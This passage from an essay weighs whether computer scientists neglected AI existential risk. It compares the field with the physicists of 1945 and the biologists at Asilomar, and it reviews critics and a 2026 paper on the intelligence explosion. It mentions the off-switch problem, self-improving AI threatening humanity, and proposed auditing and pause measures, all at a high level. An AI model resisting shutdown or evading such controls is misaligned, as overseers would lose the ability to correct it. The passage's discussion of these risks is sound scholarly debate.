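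Other parts of the subject are the responsibility of people outside computer science. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) has sections on the concentration of power, the moral status of digital minds and the governance of outer space. Training in computer science is little help with any of these. Economists know more than computer scientists about unemployment, and funders had more power than any professor to change what researchers worked on.

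University computer scientists were best placed to observe AI during the decades when there was least to observe, and they were losing that position by the time there was more. Companies now see the newest systems first, but they may not foresee the consequences better. Their researchers are less sceptical of explosive growth than the academics whom Field and colleagues interviewed, and either group could be wrong.

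The claim that they did not study the subject is also too strong, given the early writers and Russell's own career. NZ Herald reports that more than 1,000 universities have used his textbook, so a great many students owned a book that raised the question of what would happen if AI succeeded. It is unclear how many read that far, since the question comes at the end of more than 900 pages. In February 2020 he lectured at AAAI's annual conference on "How Not to Destroy the World with AI", as Carnegie Council (2020) notes. In spring 2021 he lectured on the future of AI in Berkeley's main undergraduate AI course, which he taught with Dawn Song, and quoted Turing's warning on his slides. That winter he became the first computer scientist to give the BBC's Reith Lectures, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell* (2021). His colleagues did not stop him from doing this work,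 but few of them joined him for years.

### Would earlier work have helped?

Russell's 2014 plan for getting started was modest. About a dozen researchers would go on a retreat for a week or two and draw up a technical framework. He thought it would then take a few years to publish the framework and get useful results.

Events roughly followed his plan. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for research soon after. By the end of 2016, researchers had published the off-switch model and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. If two years were enough then, the participants in "The Big Picture" could perhaps have done something similar by the early 2000s.

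The field had at least one tool for controlling AI by 2000, when Russell and Andrew Ng, then a doctoral student, published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning. In this method, a program watches a person's behaviour and infers what that person is trying to achieve. Research that built on the idea produced the off-switch model sixteen years later. Ng helped invent this tool, though he later dismissed worries about evil AI. A defender of the field can say that ordinary research produced the useful idea without anyone worrying about superintelligence. A critic can reply that sixteen years passed before anyone used it to ask when a machine would let people switch it off.

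Earlier work might also have done harm. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a program by asking people which of two short clips of its behaviour they preferred, intending it to help with badly specified goals. OpenAI later used a version of it to make language models follow instructions, which made ChatGPT pleasant enough to use that it started a commercial race. Discovering the method in 2007 would not have produced ChatGPT, since nobody had the models, but what happened later shows how safety research can make a dangerous technology easier to sell. Critch and Krueger describe another danger, that a technique which works on today's systems but fails on more powerful ones may give people a false sense of security.

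Earlier research would probably have advanced the theory by some years, but nobody can say whether that would have made the world safer. Blame doesn't require proof of harm, since a driver who runs a red light is at fault even if the road is empty. But people can be blamed only for ignoring a warning they could have seen, and the warning signs in AI were faint until well after 2000.

### The physicists of 1945

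People who think the field failed often compare it with nuclear physics. In June 1945 the Nobel laureate James Franck chaired a committee of seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory. They wrote that scientists could once disclaim responsibility for how their discoveries were used, but that nuclear weapons were too dangerous for that. They predicted that the United States would keep its monopoly for a few years at most and that a surprise attack on Japan would make an arms race more likely. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island.

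Franck took the report to Washington, but it did not change policy on using the bomb. A committee advising the Secretary of War had already recommended using the bomb without warning. Four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, then advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima eight weeks after the date on the report. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, much as Franck's committee had expected.

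The Chicago scientists could write so precisely because they knew the mechanism, the approximate power of the weapon and the customer. An AI researcher in 1975 knew none of these things. The physicists also gave their warning late. They wrote their report three years into the project, when the work was nearly complete and they had lost most of their influence. An equivalent warning from computer scientists would come only a few weeks before the first use of a superintelligent machine.

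Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, had begun much earlier, and he had got the idea from science fiction. In 1932 he read the novel in which H. G. Wells had described atomic bombs. The following year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, within days of Ernest Rutherford dismissing the prospect of atomic power as "moonshine". Szilard patented the chain reaction and in 1936 assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because Wells had shown him what it might mean. In 1939 he asked other physicists not to publish their measurements on fission, but a team in Paris published anyway.

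Szilard is the best precedent for what critics wanted from computer scientists. He took a story seriously, worked out which part was physically possible, and acted before anyone could build a bomb. But he failed to keep the results secret, and then, fearing a German bomb, he helped persuade the American government to start building one. Several AI laboratories were likewise started by people who feared what somebody else would do with the technology.

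### The biologists of 1975

Molecular biologists had more success, though their problem was easier. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher who heard about the plan from one of Berg's students, telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain kinds of gene-splicing until they understood the risks better.

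In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists but also some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to restart most recombinant DNA research under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated danger. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. The American government turned the recommendations into rules the next year. For some experiments, the rules allowed no more than about one bacterium in a hundred million to survive outside the laboratory. The feared epidemics did not occur, and officials relaxed the rules within a few years.

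Berg and his colleagues did what Russell argues for. They raised a speculative danger that had not yet harmed anyone, and they accepted delays to their own research. But they were worried about a particular experiment, and they could count how many bacteria survived. Few laboratories could do the work, most American ones relied on the same government agency for funding, and there was hardly any industry yet. They also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, which made agreement easier. The AAAI panel also met at Asilomar, in 2009, but it had no experiment to postpone.

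In 2014 Russell expected advanced AI to be easier to police than biology, because nearly anyone can splice genes in a crude laboratory, while a superintelligent system would need substantial equipment and expertise. His description fits the largest models today, which only a few companies can afford to train. But an agreement would still be harder to reach than Berg's was, because those companies are competing with one another and spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

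### The opposite charge

Some scholars think academics have said far too much about AI's long-run future. In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of AGI to a group of related ideologies that they connected with the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century. They argued that companies use talk of "safety" and of benefiting humanity to avoid accountability for the harm they do now, especially to marginalised groups. They also argued that nobody can test whether AGI is safe, because engineers test a system such as a bridge or a translation program against a specification, and a machine meant to do everything can't be given one.

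The history has little bearing on whether AGI is dangerous, but the point about testing is strong. It also supports much of what Russell says, because it gives a reason to think AGI would be unsafe. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should instead build systems with defined tasks, which someone frightened of superintelligence could also support.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a different case in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve quickly. They think this will give people time to keep control. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things worse by concentrating power, so they prefer policies that help society withstand many kinds of shock. Their essay answers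 the question "What if we succeed?" with reasons that others can check. The gap would be much smaller if computer scientists had published more essays like it in 1995 or 2005.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) tested the quality of the academic literature. They searched two large databases of journal articles for work on AI and existential risk, found 188 different items and kept 81 for close reading. They report that these contain bold claims with little support, loose talk of machines becoming conscious, and very little on companies, infrastructure or politics. They also point out that backing from eminent scientists gives such ideas legitimacy and media attention. In September 2023, for example, the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about extinction from AI that many scientists had signed.

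The review probably misses much of what computer scientists write, because it included only original journal articles and the field publishes mainly at conferences. The off-switch model, for example, would not have qualified. So the review may describe a subject that specialists have stayed away from, in which case its complaint is as much about their absence as about speculation. This also suggests that the two charges are connected. If a field publishes little on a subject for forty years and its most famous members then sound an alarm, outsiders have little literature to check their claims against and must rely on their reputations.

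The complaint that present harms are neglected is partly about scarce attention. Critch and Krueger reply that some work addresses both present harms and long-run risks, because problems of fairness, accountability and transparency could become matters of survival if AI systems come to run much more of the world. That is true of some research, but legislatures have limited time, and debating extinction leaves them less of it for surveillance.

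The two sides seem to care about much the same things. Koçak and colleagues compared the arguments of podcast guests and found that disagreement about existential risk comes mainly from differing forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests aren't a sample of the field, and software sorted their arguments. But if the finding holds for academics, each side is accusing the other of negligence over a question that evidence could help to settle.

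### Scientists who changed course

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Part of him regretted his life's work, and he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. The excuse is probably correct as a claim about cause and effect. But everyone in a large field can make the same excuse, which is why together they can produce something that many of them don't want.

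Bengio gave a longer account on his website in August 2023. He had known the arguments about risk for years, including Russell's, but had thought human-level machines were at least decades away. After trying ChatGPT, he shortened his estimate to between five and twenty years. He suspected that researchers find such risks hard to accept partly because they want to feel good about their work. Few people have described from experience how a serious scientist can understand a warning and not act on it. His explanation is incomplete, because in 2015 he also had a technical reason for doubt, a possible wall of complexity. ChatGPT did not disprove it, since such a wall could still exist somewhere above the human level.

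Bengio has since changed his work as well as his public statements. He chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, led one of the groups drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and in 2025 founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to design AI without goals of its own. Russell has revised his textbook, and told a reporter that he and his colleagues "got it all wrong". Concern extends beyond the West. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* lists Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, with Hinton and Bengio among those who have warned that self-improving machines could threaten humanity's survival.

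Chan and colleagues published their paper on the intelligence explosion on 28 September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, the paper came from a programme at the University of Cambridge, and its more than 20 authors wrote in a personal capacity. The authors include Hinton and Bengio, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, the economist Anton Korinek, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Two others are Russell's co-teacher Dawn Song, who now also works for Meta, and Eric Horvitz, who co-chaired AAAI's sceptical panel of 2009. LeCun, who shared computing's highest prize with Hinton and Bengio, took no part, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

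They want governments to place auditors inside the leading companies, make the companies report how much of their research AI performs, and prepare ways to slow or stop dangerous work. They also suggest a limit on how fast AI's abilities grow and international agreements to pace progress, with verification tools ready in advance. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, adds that they consider an intelligence explosion far from certain. Shortages of computing power, slow training runs, tasks that resist automation or diminishing returns could prevent it.

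The paper addresses its advice to policymakers, so it is more a warning than an admission of fault. Several co-authors work for the companies they want governments to restrain. Their jobs make them well informed, as Franck's committee was, and also let them do some of what they recommend without waiting for a law. University computer scientists such as Hinton and Bengio gave the paper much of its authority, but much of its evidence came from Anthropic and OpenAI.
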